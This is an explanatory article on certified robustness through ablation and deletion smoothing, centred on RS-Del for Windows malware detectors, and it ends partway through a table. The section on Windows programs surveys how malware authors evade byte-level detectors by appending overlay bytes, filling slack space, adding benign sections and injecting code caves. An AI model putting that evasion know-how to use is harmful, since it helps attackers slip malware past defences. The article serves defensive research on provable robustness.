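# Ablation and deletion smoothing certificates for malware, point clouds, object detection and text

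## How removing most of an input can certify a prediction

Ablation smoothing and deletion smoothing protect a machine-learning classifier against small malicious changes to its input. Both make many copies of the input, remove most of the content from each copy, classify every copy and return the label with the most votes. An attacker who controls only a small part of the input can influence only the copies that retain some of that part. Each vote the attacker changes reduces the winning label's lead over any rival by at most two. If the winning label leads by more than twice the number of votes the attacker can influence, the prediction cannot change, and a short calculation proves this. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, published the ablation method for images in 2019. Other researchers have since extended the idea to executable files,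 sets of 3D points, object detectors and text, where an attacker can insert or delete content as well as overwrite it.

### Attacks, defences and certificates

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as evasion because the attacker modifies what the trained model receives in use without changing the model itself. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, give the example of a sticker that stops a classifier from recognising a stop sign, though people still can.

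Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model specifies exactly which changes the attacker may make, for instance "overwrite any 100 bytes of the file with any values". Researchers usually also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence. An adaptive attack is one that uses this knowledge.

NIST observes that most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work. Such defences have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and a seventh in part, while staying within the threat models that the designers had chosen. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's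 error. All seven defences made the gradient hard to use but did not remove the adversarial examples, so the attacks worked again once Athalye and colleagues found ways to recover a usable gradient. Because an attacker needs only one success, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

A certificate is a proof that no change within the threat model, even from an attack not yet invented, alters the prediction for a given input. The certified radius is the largest number of changes that the proof covers.

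Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate bounds only the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. The certified prediction may still be wrong, and the input may already be an adversarial example, since those can be certified too. A useless classifier that gives every input the same label would have a certificate for every input.

For this reason, papers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and certifies against attacks of a stated size. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's 2020 classifier had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.6% against an attacker who may repaint any one 5-by-5-pixel square.

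### The vote and its bound

The method uses two classifiers. The base classifier is an ordinary model, usually a neural network, that labels one reduced copy of the input at a time. The smoothed classifier has no parameters of its own and returns the label the base classifier gives most often over random reduced copies. This construction comes from randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for that method, using the most common label over many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise added to the whole image.

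Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, remove pixels instead of adding noise as Cohen and colleagues do. They keep *k* randomly chosen pixels out of *d* and replace the rest with a null symbol that differs from every colour, including black. In a greyscale image, a pixel of brightness *s* becomes the pair (*s*, 1 − *s*) and the null symbol becomes (0, 0). They train the base classifier on these images so that it learns to classify from the remaining pixels. Marking the removed pixels improves the certificates. A scheme from the same year, by Lee and colleagues, replaced pixels with random values without marking which pixels were real. Its median certified radius on handwritten digits was 4 pixels, against 8 for ablation.

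The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose the input has *d* elements, each reduced copy keeps *k* of them, and the attacker alters *r*. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. There are C(*d*, *k*) equally likely choices of which positions to keep, and C(*d* − *r*, *k*) of them avoid every altered position. For each of those, the copy made from the original input and the copy made from the altered input are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label. The attacker can influence only the remaining choices, whose share of the total is

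Δ = 1 − C(*d* − *r*, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*).

In the worst case, the attack switches the votes of all those copies from the winning label to a single rival. The winner's share *p* then falls to *p* − Δ, and the rival's rises by Δ. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever *p* − Δ is greater than one half. With more than two labels, a lead of more than 2Δ over the runner-up is also enough, and this is easier to meet when the losing votes are spread across several labels.

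The argument holds for any base classifier architecture and any values the attacker writes. It also holds if the attacker knows the whole procedure, because *p* is the share over all possible choices, not over one particular draw.

If an input has 100,000 elements, each copy keeps 500, and an attacker alters 100, then any one kept element is unaltered with probability 0.999. All 500 are unaltered with probability of roughly 0.999 to the power 500, or 0.61. The probability that a copy contains at least one altered element, Δ, is therefore about 0.39, and the winning label needs a vote share above about 0.89 for certification.

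In the same setting, Δ exceeds one half once 139 elements are altered, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. Keeping 50 elements instead of 500 raises this limit to nearly 1,400 and lowers the share of votes needed to certify against 100 alterations to about 0.55. But the base classifier must then recognise the input from one element in 2,000.

Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Accuracy was 32% with 5 pixels kept and 96.7% with 45, at which point the median image was certified against 8 altered pixels. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered that median to 4. Smoothing reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best setting reached 61%, against about 76% for the same network without smoothing, and the median image was certified against 16 altered pixels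 out of 50,176.

A certified radius can also fall well short of a classifier's real resistance. When Levine and Feizi attacked their 45-pixel MNIST classifier, the attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels, nearly four times the certified 8. The true figure lies between the two. A better attack might need fewer than 31, and a proof that used some knowledge of the base classifier might certify more than 8.

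Without such knowledge, the certificate can hardly be improved, as one can show with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests. Among all base classifiers that would produce the observed vote share on the original input, the lemma identifies the one whose share for the winning label drops furthest on the altered input. This classifier votes for the winning label on the reduced copies that are most likely to come from the original input relative to the altered one. A certificate that holds for it holds for every base classifier with the observed vote share.

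Cohen and colleagues used this reasoning for Gaussian noise. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied it to ablation in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, without assumptions about the base classifier, the 2Δ condition gives the largest radius that can be certified for the winning label, apart from a small gain from rounding.

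### Counting every vote or sampling them

The share *p* in the formula runs over all possible reduced copies, and there are usually far too many to classify. Choosing 45 pixels out of 784, for example, gives about 4 × 10^73 copies. The smoothed classifier therefore estimates *p* from copies drawn at random. Because a sample can overstate *p* by chance, the certificate uses a lower confidence bound, a number calculated from the sample that exceeds the true *p* with probability at most α. With that bound in place of *p*, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α. Here α limits the chance that sampling error makes the certificate wrong, not the fraction of attacks that succeed.

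Cohen and colleagues use a small sample to pick the label that is likely the most common, then a larger, independent sample to bound its share. Reusing the first sample would favour a label that had come up often by chance. They used 100 and 100,000 draws with α = 0.001, and certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 and 10,000 draws with α = 0.05.

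Sample size matters most close to the threshold. In the example with 100,000 elements, the winner needs a share of just over 0.89. If 91 of 100 sampled copies vote for it, the lower bound at α = 0.05 is about 0.85, which is too low for a certificate. If 9,100 of 10,000 do, the bound is about 0.905, which is high enough. Sampling also limits the certificate when every vote agrees. The bound after *n* unanimous votes is α to the power 1/*n*, or 0.933 for 100 votes and α = 0.001. This covers 113 altered elements, compared with 138 if the vote were known to be unanimous across all possible copies.

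The certificate applies to the true majority label, but a deployed system has to estimate that label from a sample, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can sometimes push the vote near a tie and make the system abstain.

If there are few possible copies, the base classifier can label all of them, and the certificate is deterministic, with no failure probability α. Levine and Feizi (2020) achieved this by restricting the threat model to a single square patch. Each copy keeps one vertical band of the image, and bands that run off the edge wrap around, so an image 32 pixels wide has just 32 copies. A patch *m* pixels wide touches *m* + *s* − 1 of the bands of width *s*. With bands of 4 pixels and a patch of 5, the attacker can affect 8 of the 32 votes, so a lead of more than 16 votes certifies the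 prediction.

This deterministic certificate is limited because its count depends on the altered pixels being neighbours. Eight single pixels spaced evenly across the same image would touch every band, so the certificate gives no protection against them. Voting over separate chunks of a file relies on the same kind of count.

### Outside image classification

This reasoning assumes that inputs have a fixed size and that each position means the same thing before and after the attack. Program files and sentences vary in length, so keeping a fixed number *k* of elements could keep half of one input and a thousandth of another. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) adapted ablation to program files by keeping a fixed fraction of each file instead.

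Insertions do more damage because one byte added at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one position. The natural measure for ablation is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, which is undefined once the lengths differ. Trimming the last byte restores the length but not the alignment, so nearly every position may still hold a different value. In the worked example, 139 differing positions are enough to void any certificate, and a single inserted byte can produce tens of thousands.

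Deletion smoothing avoids this problem by removing elements at random and closing the gaps, so the original file and the lengthened one can shrink to the same shorter sequence. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that this overlap is enough for a certificate, even against insertions and substitutions, which the smoothing itself never performs. The guarantee is stated in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues judged the Neyman-Pearson calculation intractable for edit distance and accepted a looser bound.

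A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surface of an object. Adding a point doesn't shift the others, but it changes the size of the input. Gaussian smoothing requires a fixed size, so it can only handle attackers who move existing points. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead classifies random subsets of the points. A subset is free of the attack if all its points appear in both the original and the altered cloud. The overlap of two unordered sets is easy to count, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies and the resulting bound is tight.

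Object detectors raise a different difficulty because they return a list of boxes rather than a single label that one vote can decide. Each box has a position, a label and a confidence score, and the number of boxes depends on the image. Two reduced copies may yield boxes that overlap without matching, so the vote first needs a rule for when two boxes refer to the same object. The proof also has to cover something narrower than the whole prediction, because an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian needs to change a different part of the list than one who wants to invent a pedestrian.

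## Windows programs, the detectors that read their bytes, and the edits that evade them

Huang and colleagues tested deletion smoothing on Windows programs because more datasets, detectors and published attacks exist for them than for other executables. The layout of a Windows program determines which bytes an attacker can change without breaking it, and so which changes a useful certificate must cover.

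### The layout of a Windows program

*Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Windows uses for programs. Each file begins with a header that dates from DOS, the operating system that came before Windows. Modern Windows needs only two of its fields, a two-byte signature and a four-byte pointer to the main header. The main header contains general settings. One of these is the file alignment, a number of bytes, and every section of the program must start at a multiple of it. The section table comes next, and its entry for each section gives the section's name, its position in the file, its address in memory, and whether the program may write to it or run it as code.

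The sections hold the program's code and its data, such as text and icons. Each section has to start at a multiple of the alignment, so the compiler fills the end of the previous one with zeros, called slack space. With an alignment of 512 bytes, a section with 1,300 bytes of content takes up 1,536 bytes, of which 236 are slack. Anything after the last section is the overlay, which Windows does not load when the program starts.

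Windows finds most of these parts through pointers. Raff, Barker and colleagues point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) that the parts can therefore go in almost any order without changing what the program does, as long as the pointers still lead to the right places. Byte 40,000 may hold code in one version of a program and part of an icon in another.

### Detectors that read raw bytes

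Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs a suspicious program in an isolated environment and records its behaviour. It takes more computing power, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects the test environment. Smoothing needs a static detector because a program with most of its bytes missing generally cannot run.

Older antivirus products rely on signatures, hand-written rules that each recognise a small family of malware and usually miss anything new. Detectors trained with machine learning can generalise further. Some use features, which are measurements that software extracts from the file. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) describes a detector that uses 2,381 features, such as the number of imported functions and the frequency of each byte value. Other detectors take the raw bytes and learn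 their own features.

Raff and colleagues' neural network MalConv is the usual example of a raw-byte detector and the base classifier in much of the work on malware certificates. It typically reads only the first 2 MB of a file. Shorter files are padded to that length with a special symbol.

MalConv first converts each byte into eight numbers, which it learns during training. Using the byte's own value, from 0 to 255, would treat 65 and 66 as similar, though in a program they may stand for unrelated instructions. MalConv then divides the file into consecutive windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each window. A filter is a set of learned weights that responds strongly to a particular pattern of bytes. The convolution is gated, which means that a second set of weights produces a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each response and can suppress it.

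The network then applies global max pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest response from anywhere in the file. A final layer combines the 128 remaining numbers into a probability that the file is malware. Trained on 400,000 files, MalConv reached 88.1% and 89.6% accuracy on two test sets, with malicious and harmless files weighted equally. Training on two million files raised these figures to 94.0% and 90.9%.

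Raff and colleagues used the maximum rather than the average because a pattern that indicates malware may occur only once in a file. Averaging would dilute it across thousands of unremarkable windows. This matters most when someone has hidden malware inside an ordinary program, since nearly all of that file is harmless.

### How one strong pattern can sway the result

The same design helps attackers. A 2 MB file has 4,195 windows, but at most 128 of them can affect the result (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018, *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*). Suppose one filter responds to a pattern that is common in harmless software, and its highest response in a malicious file is 0.2. If an attacker adds a window with a response of 3, the final layer receives 3 instead of 0.2, wherever in the file the window lies. Other filters still respond to the malicious windows, but the new evidence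 can outweigh their responses.

Suciu and colleagues trained MalConv on 12.5 million programs and appended bytes to 400 malicious files that it had detected. When they used the gradient to choose the bytes, 13% of the files evaded detection with 500 added bytes, and 71% did with 10,000. No files evaded detection with random bytes, so the added length alone did not cause the misses. The same attack with 10,000 bytes succeeded only 1% of the time against a MalConv trained on 8,598 programs, even though that detector was much less accurate. Testing a model trained on a small dataset can therefore badly understate the danger to one trained on a large dataset.

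One remedy is to prevent the final layer from counting any pattern as evidence that a file is harmless. This lowers accuracy, because such evidence is useful. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured an accuracy of 88.4% for a MalConv with this restriction, against 98.6% for the ordinary version.

A detector can also take into account where a pattern appears. Demetrio and colleagues tested a network that combines neighbouring stretches of the file in several stages, so its features keep some information about location. All the attacks they tried worked well against MalConv, but only those that shifted the file's content worked against this network.

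MalConv also depends heavily on the headers. Raff and colleagues traced which windows contributed to its results on 224 files and found that 58% to 61% of those windows lay in the PE header. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) concludes that the network concentrates on the wrong parts of the file. An attacker therefore has a reason to edit header bytes that don't affect the running program.

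Smoothing limits the influence of any single region, but a small part of a program may contain too little information for the base classifier. Raff and colleagues also trained networks on separate chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, and these networks often reached only 65% to 80% accuracy on new files. Most chunks contain standard code that harmless programs share, so labelling every chunk of a malicious file "malicious" makes the network memorise its training data. Malware hidden in a large ordinary program is especially hard to detect by majority vote, since most of the file is harmless.

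### Edits that keep the program working

Someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel, but a malware author needs a file that still runs and does its damage, and one wrong byte in an instruction can crash it. According to Demetrio and colleagues, the attacker can either restrict the changes to places where they cannot affect the program, or make riskier changes and run each result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The checking takes time, which favours the first approach.

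A certificate does not have to model this constraint. One that covers every file within a given number of edits also covers many that no longer run. Huang and colleagues explain that this makes the guarantee stronger than necessary but still valid. They add that excluding the broken files would be very hard because nobody has a workable description of all the files that behave like the original.

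Appending bytes is easy for the attacker because Windows does not load the overlay, so the new bytes can have any value and need not form valid instructions. The main limits come from the detector. The original content still affects its result, and MalConv does not read past 2 MB. In a sample of 200 malicious files, Suciu and colleagues found that 13% were already too long for appended bytes to have any effect.

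Slack space gives an attacker the same freedom to choose byte values, but only within the existing gaps. To get more room, an attacker can open space between the headers and the first section, or enlarge the unused areas in and around the sections, known as code caves. GAMMA, an attack from 2020, adds whole sections taken from harmless programs. Other attacks change the code itself by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, or by moving pieces of code to a new section and linking them with jumps.

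The table gives the size and shape of each edit. The number of changed bytes matters for a certificate in edit distance. For chunk voting, it matters whether those bytes form one block, and for any method that relies on fixed positions, it matters whether the edit moves later content. The medians are edit distances that Huang and colleagues measured on 500 attacked files. The tested sizes for appended bytes come from Suciu and colleagues, and those for space after the headers come from *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024).

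| Edit | Bytes changed | One block or several | Does later content move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes appended to the overlay | 500 to 10,000 tested | One block at the end | No |
| Slack space filled | 34.7 KB median, including some overlay bytes | Several blocks | No |
| Unused DOS header bytes overwritten | 58 bytes median | One block, apart from the fields Windows needs | No |
| Other header fields changed | 17 bytes median | Several short fields | No |
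| Space opened after the headers | 1,024 to 4,096 tested | One block, plus positions in the section table | Yes, all sections |
| Benign sections added (GAMMA) | 2.10 MB median | Several blocks, plus header entries | Not the original sections, if the new ones follow them |
| Sections enlarged (code caves) | Varies | Several blocks, plus header entries | Yes, everything after the first enlarged section |
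| Instructions replaced with equivalents | Varies | Scattered through the code | Usually not |
| Code displaced to a new section | 17.2 KB median | Scattered through the code, plus the new section | Mostly not |

The largest median is more than 100,000 times the smallest, so a certificate can cover typical header edits and still be far too small for GAMMA. The sizes also depend on how researchers set up each attack; for instance, Saha and colleagues limited displaced code to 1% of the file's size.

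Even an attack that inserts a single block can change bytes elsewhere. An attacker who opens space after the headers must also update the section table with the sections' new positions, or Windows will load the sections from the wrong places. These changes take up a few bytes per section and lie close to the inserted block. A large chunk may contain both the block and the changes, but if the chunks are small, the two can fall into different chunks and affect an additional vote.

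### What attackers and security products use

Some of these edits are common outside research. According to Gibert and colleagues, malware authors have long appended content to files to hide code or data. They also use packing, which compresses or encrypts most of a program and restores it when the program runs. Of the 104 malicious files that Demetrio and colleagues collected in late 2018, 46 were packed. Many harmless programs are also packed, so packing alone does not identify malware.

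Packing replaces most of the original file, which is a much larger change than most of those in the table. A certificate for even a few thousand edits to the unpacked program therefore does not extend to the packed version. The detector has to recognise the packed file separately, and any certificate for that file covers edits made to it, not to the original.

Gibert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that detectors based on extracted features were still the most common type, although interest had shifted noticeably towards raw bytes. The feature-based detectors had also performed better in some comparisons. For example, when Demetrio and colleagues compared four detectors on the same test files, a set of decision trees using the 2,381 features outperformed all three raw-byte networks.

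*Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2024) describes MalConv2, a raw-byte detector and successor to MalConv that can process inputs of up to 100 million bytes and learns how distant parts of a file relate to each other. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) analyzes raw bytes with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and credits earlier convolutional networks with making large-scale deployment practical.

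*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) reports that some attacks developed on research models also evaded well-known antivirus software. This is evidence that the edits matter in practice, but it does not show that those products read raw bytes, since an edit can also change the features a detector extracts from the file.

### Misses and false alarms

Attackers mostly want misses, where the detector lets malware through. Huang and colleagues note that attackers have little reason to cause false alarms by making harmless files look malicious, so a certificate is more useful on a malicious file than on a harmless one. For the same reason, papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of correctly detected malicious files that an attack turns into misses. A smoothed detector can require fewer than half of the votes to flag a program, which enlarges the certified radii of malicious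 files and reduces those of harmless files.

Designers must still limit false alarms, since a detector that flagged every file would be useless. Huang and colleagues give 0.1% to 1% as the typical limit on the false-alarm rate, and they set their own detectors to 0.5%. Even that rate would produce 500 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 harmless program files.

The false alarm rate can also rise as software changes. Saha and colleagues trained a MalConv model on files from 2017 and 2020, and it correctly classified 98.91% of the test files from the 2020 collection. It raised false alarms on 12.22% of the harmless programs they gathered in 2022.

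## Deleting bytes at random and the edit-distance certificate

RS-Del, short for randomized deletion, certifies a program file against any combination of inserted, deleted and overwritten bytes whose total is within one radius. Huang and colleagues posted it in January 2023 and presented it that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

### How RS-Del labels a file

RS-Del deletes each byte of a file with probability p_del, independently of the others. It then joins the surviving bytes in their original order and passes the shortened file to the base classifier. When p_del is 99.5%, a 1 MB file shrinks to about 5,000 bytes, though the exact number varies from one randomly shortened copy to the next.

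Few instructions survive this deletion intact, because when one byte remains, the byte that originally followed it remains in only one case out of 200. Detectors trained on whole files generally do badly on such input, so Huang and colleagues trained MalConv on randomly reduced copies instead. During training only, they kept at least 500 bytes of each file, the length of one MalConv window.

To label a file, RS-Del classifies 1,000 reduced copies and counts the votes. It then classifies another 4,000 copies to calculate a lower bound on the winning label's true share, μ, with α = 0.05. RS-Del abstains if this bound is less than ν, the share a label needs to win, which is one half in an ordinary majority vote between "malicious" and "harmless". Otherwise it uses the bound in place of μ in a formula for the certified radius.

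In theory, classifying every other file within the radius would certify a file without smoothing. Huang and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 10^308 classifications for a radius of 128 bytes. RS-Del needs 5,000 classifications, all on short inputs.

### Why deletion also covers insertions and substitutions

Random deletion usually removes most or all of the bytes that an attacker adds, so the altered file often shrinks to the same copies as the original. Suppose an attacker inserts *r* bytes. When RS-Del reduces the longer file, it deletes all *r* of them with probability p_del^r. The copies in which this happens follow the same distribution as copies of the original, so a share μ of them votes for the winning label. Even if every other copy votes against that label, its new share is at least

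μ · p_del^r.

If the attacker deletes *r* bytes instead, the same reasoning works in reverse. With probability p_del^r, RS-Del deletes those same bytes from the original, and the result is then a random copy of the altered file. Let μ′ be the winning label's share on the altered file. These copies alone contribute p_del^r · (1 − μ′) to the share of votes against the label on the original. That whole share is only 1 − μ, so p_del^r · (1 − μ′) cannot exceed 1 − μ, and therefore

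μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^r.

Overwriting *r* bytes amounts to deleting *r* bytes and inserting *r* others. Multiplying the deletion bound by p_del^r, to account for the insertions, gives a new share of at least

μ − 1 + p_del^r.

The prediction stays the same as long as the relevant bound is at least ν. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius, which RS-Del rounds down to a whole number. The table shows an example with a deletion rate of 99.5%, μ = 0.98 and ν = 0.5. At that rate, RS-Del deletes all the bytes in any given set of 100 with probability 0.606.

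| Attacker's edits | Lower bound on the new share | Bound after 100 edits | Formula for the radius | Radius in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | μ · p_del^r | 0.594 | log(ν/μ) / log p_del | 134 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − μ)/p_del^r | 0.967 | log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p_del | 642 |
| Any mixture | μ − 1 + p_del^r | 0.586 | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del | 130 |

Deleting bytes helps the attacker little, because the base classifier already works with nearly all of them removed. Insertions are almost as harmful as substitutions, so knowing that the attacker can only append bytes adds just 4 bytes to the certified radius. The proof does not depend on where the new bytes are, so a payload in one block at the end of the file counts the same as one scattered throughout.

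RS-Del gives the two one-sided formulas the opposite names because Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so an attacker's insertions are counted as deletions. A reader who took the names to mean the attacker's own edits would infer a radius of 642 bytes against insertions in this example, when the proof supports only 134. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues point out that edit distance has a direction when insertions are allowed without deletions, or deletions without insertions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies deletion smoothing to text and treats the certified text as the one the attacker has already altered. Under that reading, the names match the attacker's edits.

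### The proof by longest common subsequence

Huang and colleagues prove the bound for all mixtures of edits at once. They use the longest common subsequence of the original and altered files, which is the longest series of bytes that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily adjacent. For ABCD and AXCDE, it is ACD. The original has one byte outside it, B, and the altered file has two, X and E.

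Deleting bytes can reduce either file to any selection of bytes from ACD. To reach AD, for example, RS-Del has to delete B and C from the original, or X, C and E from the altered file. It keeps two bytes either way but deletes one more from the altered file, so the probability of reaching AD from the altered file is p_del times the probability from the original. The same factor applies to every selection from ACD because the altered file is one byte longer. In general, the factor is p_del^L, where *L* is the altered file's length minus the original's.

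The base classifier gives identical copies the same label, so votes from these shared copies carry over to the altered file, scaled by p_del^L. The proof then makes two pessimistic assumptions about the remaining copies. Let *u* be the number of bytes in the original that lie outside the common subsequence. A copy of the original keeps at least one of them with probability 1 − p_del^u, and the proof assumes that all such copies voted for the winning label. The shared copies then account for at least μ − 1 + p_del^u of its share. For the altered file, the proof assumes that every copy with a byte from outside the common subsequence votes against the label. The label's new share is therefore at least

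p_del^L · (μ − 1 + p_del^u).

If the attacker overwrites *r* bytes, the length does not change and *u* is at most *r*, which gives μ − 1 + p_del^r again. Substitutions are the worst case because each one removes an original byte and adds a new one at the cost of a single edit. Any other mixture of *r* edits gives a bound at least as high. Setting μ − 1 + p_del^r equal to ν and solving for *r* gives the main formula:

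certified radius = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del, rounded down.

A proof with the Neyman-Pearson lemma would need the exact probability that random deletion reduces each file to a given copy. This is hard to calculate because many different deletions can leave the same copy. If a program contains thousands of zero bytes, for instance, an enormous number of different deletions could leave the same copy with ten zeros in a row. Huang and colleagues use only one matching between the two files in their proof.

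This makes the bound loose when byte values repeat. The bound is exact when the overwritten values and the new ones occur nowhere else in the file, because a base classifier could then detect every copy that contains one of them and vote accordingly. Real programs repeat byte values constantly, so a proof that accounted for this might certify somewhat more.

With more than two labels, the attacker can also raise the runner-up's share. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues show that *r* edits raise it by at most 1 − p_del^r. The winner therefore needs a lead of more than 2(1 − p_del^r), which is the 2Δ condition from ablation with Δ = 1 − p_del^r.

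### The largest possible radius

As with ablation, even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius. With μ = 1, a majority vote requires p_del^r to be at least one half. Since the natural logarithm of p_del is no greater than −(1 − p_del), the radius cannot exceed

0.693 / (1 − p_del),

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

The medians that Huang and colleagues report are at or just below this limit. At deletion rates of 97% and 99%, they are 22 and 68 bytes, the largest whole numbers the formula allows. At 99.5%, the median is 137 bytes and the maximum is 138. This difference is due to sampling alone, because 4,000 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.99925 rather than 1. At 99.9%, the median is 688 bytes out of a possible 692.

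At least half of the test files therefore received nearly unanimous votes. A more accurate base classifier could bring more files up to the limit, but neither it nor more sampling could raise the median much. With a majority vote, only a higher deletion rate can raise the median substantially.

Dividing both sides of the limit by the file's length shows that the share of a file RS-Del can certify is at most 0.693 divided by the average number of bytes kept. To certify changes to 1% of a file of any length, the base classifier therefore has to work from an average of about 70 bytes or fewer.

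For a 1 MB file, 1% is 10,000 bytes, the largest payload that Suciu and colleagues appended in their attacks on MalConv. The 70 bytes left after deletion would fill about a seventh of one MalConv window. Certifying against GAMMA's median edit of 2.1 MB would leave less than one byte of the file on average.

### Accuracy and certified radius on two datasets

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two sets of Windows programs, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. Sleipnir2 has 13,904 test files. They took its malicious files from VirusShare, a public malware repository, and its harmless ones from a Windows 7 installation to which they had added over 300 software packages. VTFeed has 27,832 test files and comes from two weeks of submissions in 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. VTFeed's creators labelled a file malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and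 harmless if none did. They excluded all other files, which were the most doubtful cases.

The researchers could not use VTFeed on their computing cluster because of its terms of use, and they report results for only two deletion rates on it. Without smoothing, MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.9% on both datasets.

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Average bytes left of a 1 MB file | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Median radius as a share of file size |
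|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 100,000 | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 50,000 | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 0.0052% |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 30,000 | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.0093% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 10,000 | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 5,000 | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.2269% |
| VTFeed | 97% | 30,000 | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.0045% |
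| VTFeed | 99% | 10,000 | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.0122% |

On Sleipnir2, accuracy hardly changes until the deletion rate exceeds 99.5%. At that rate, RS-Del classified 91% of the test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. It abstained on 0.2% of files, compared with 3.4% at a deletion rate of 99.9%.

On VTFeed, smoothing with a median certified radius of 68 bytes lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with less than one point on Sleipnir2. A deletion rate that works well on one collection of programs can therefore be too high for another, and the favourable results at 99.5% deletion come only from Sleipnir2.

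Surprisingly, MalConv can still classify programs with 99.5% of their bytes missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that some signals survive deletion. For example, the length of a reduced copy indicates the size of the original file, and a few thousand random bytes give a good estimate of how often each byte value occurs. The same evidence may also appear in several places, so some of it remains.

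They add that 1,000 copies together draw on much of the file. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the copies would cover about 63% of it. But the base classifier has to label each copy separately, using only 0.1% of the file, and the vote cannot combine clues from different copies.

The certified radius in bytes barely depends on a file's length, because the limit depends only on the deletion rate and the threshold. The radius therefore varies widely as a share of file size. At a 99.5% deletion rate, it ranged from 0 to 9% of the file across the Sleipnir2 test set, with a median of 0.06%. Longer inputs can often tolerate more deletion, so in *AdaptDel* Huang and colleagues let the deletion rate rise with length and test this on text.

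A certificate for 128 edits to a 10 KB file covers more than 10^606 different files, because each edit can occur almost anywhere and introduce almost any byte value. All these files are within 128 edits of the original, so the certificate does not cover a large payload.

Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours of GPU time to certify the Sleipnir2 test set at a deletion rate of 95%, or about 17 seconds per file. MalConv without smoothing classified the same set in 5 minutes. On VTFeed, certification at a deletion rate of 97% took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file. At 17 seconds per file, certifying the 100,000 program files on one computer would take nearly 20 days.

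Most of this time went into making the reduced copies, which the researchers did on an ordinary processor with unoptimised code. For a 1 MB file and a deletion rate of 99%, preparing 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds, and running MalConv on them took 0.04 seconds. Better code could therefore reduce the running time considerably. A user who only needs a prediction can also skip the 4,000 copies for the certificate.

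### Lower thresholds for malicious files

RS-Del can certify a larger radius for malicious files by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a program. If the threshold is 5% and every copy of a file is voted malicious, an attacker has to change more than 95% of the votes to "harmless" to hide it. This raises the maximum radius for malicious files from 0.693/(1 − p_del) to about 3.0/(1 − p_del), more than four times as large.

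A file now needs more than 95% of the votes to be classified as harmless, so an attacker who controls just over 5% of the copies can cause a false alarm. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results on Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with the maximum possible radius in brackets. They kept the false-alarm rate at 0.5% throughout.

| Share of malicious votes needed | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, harmless files | Malicious files missed |
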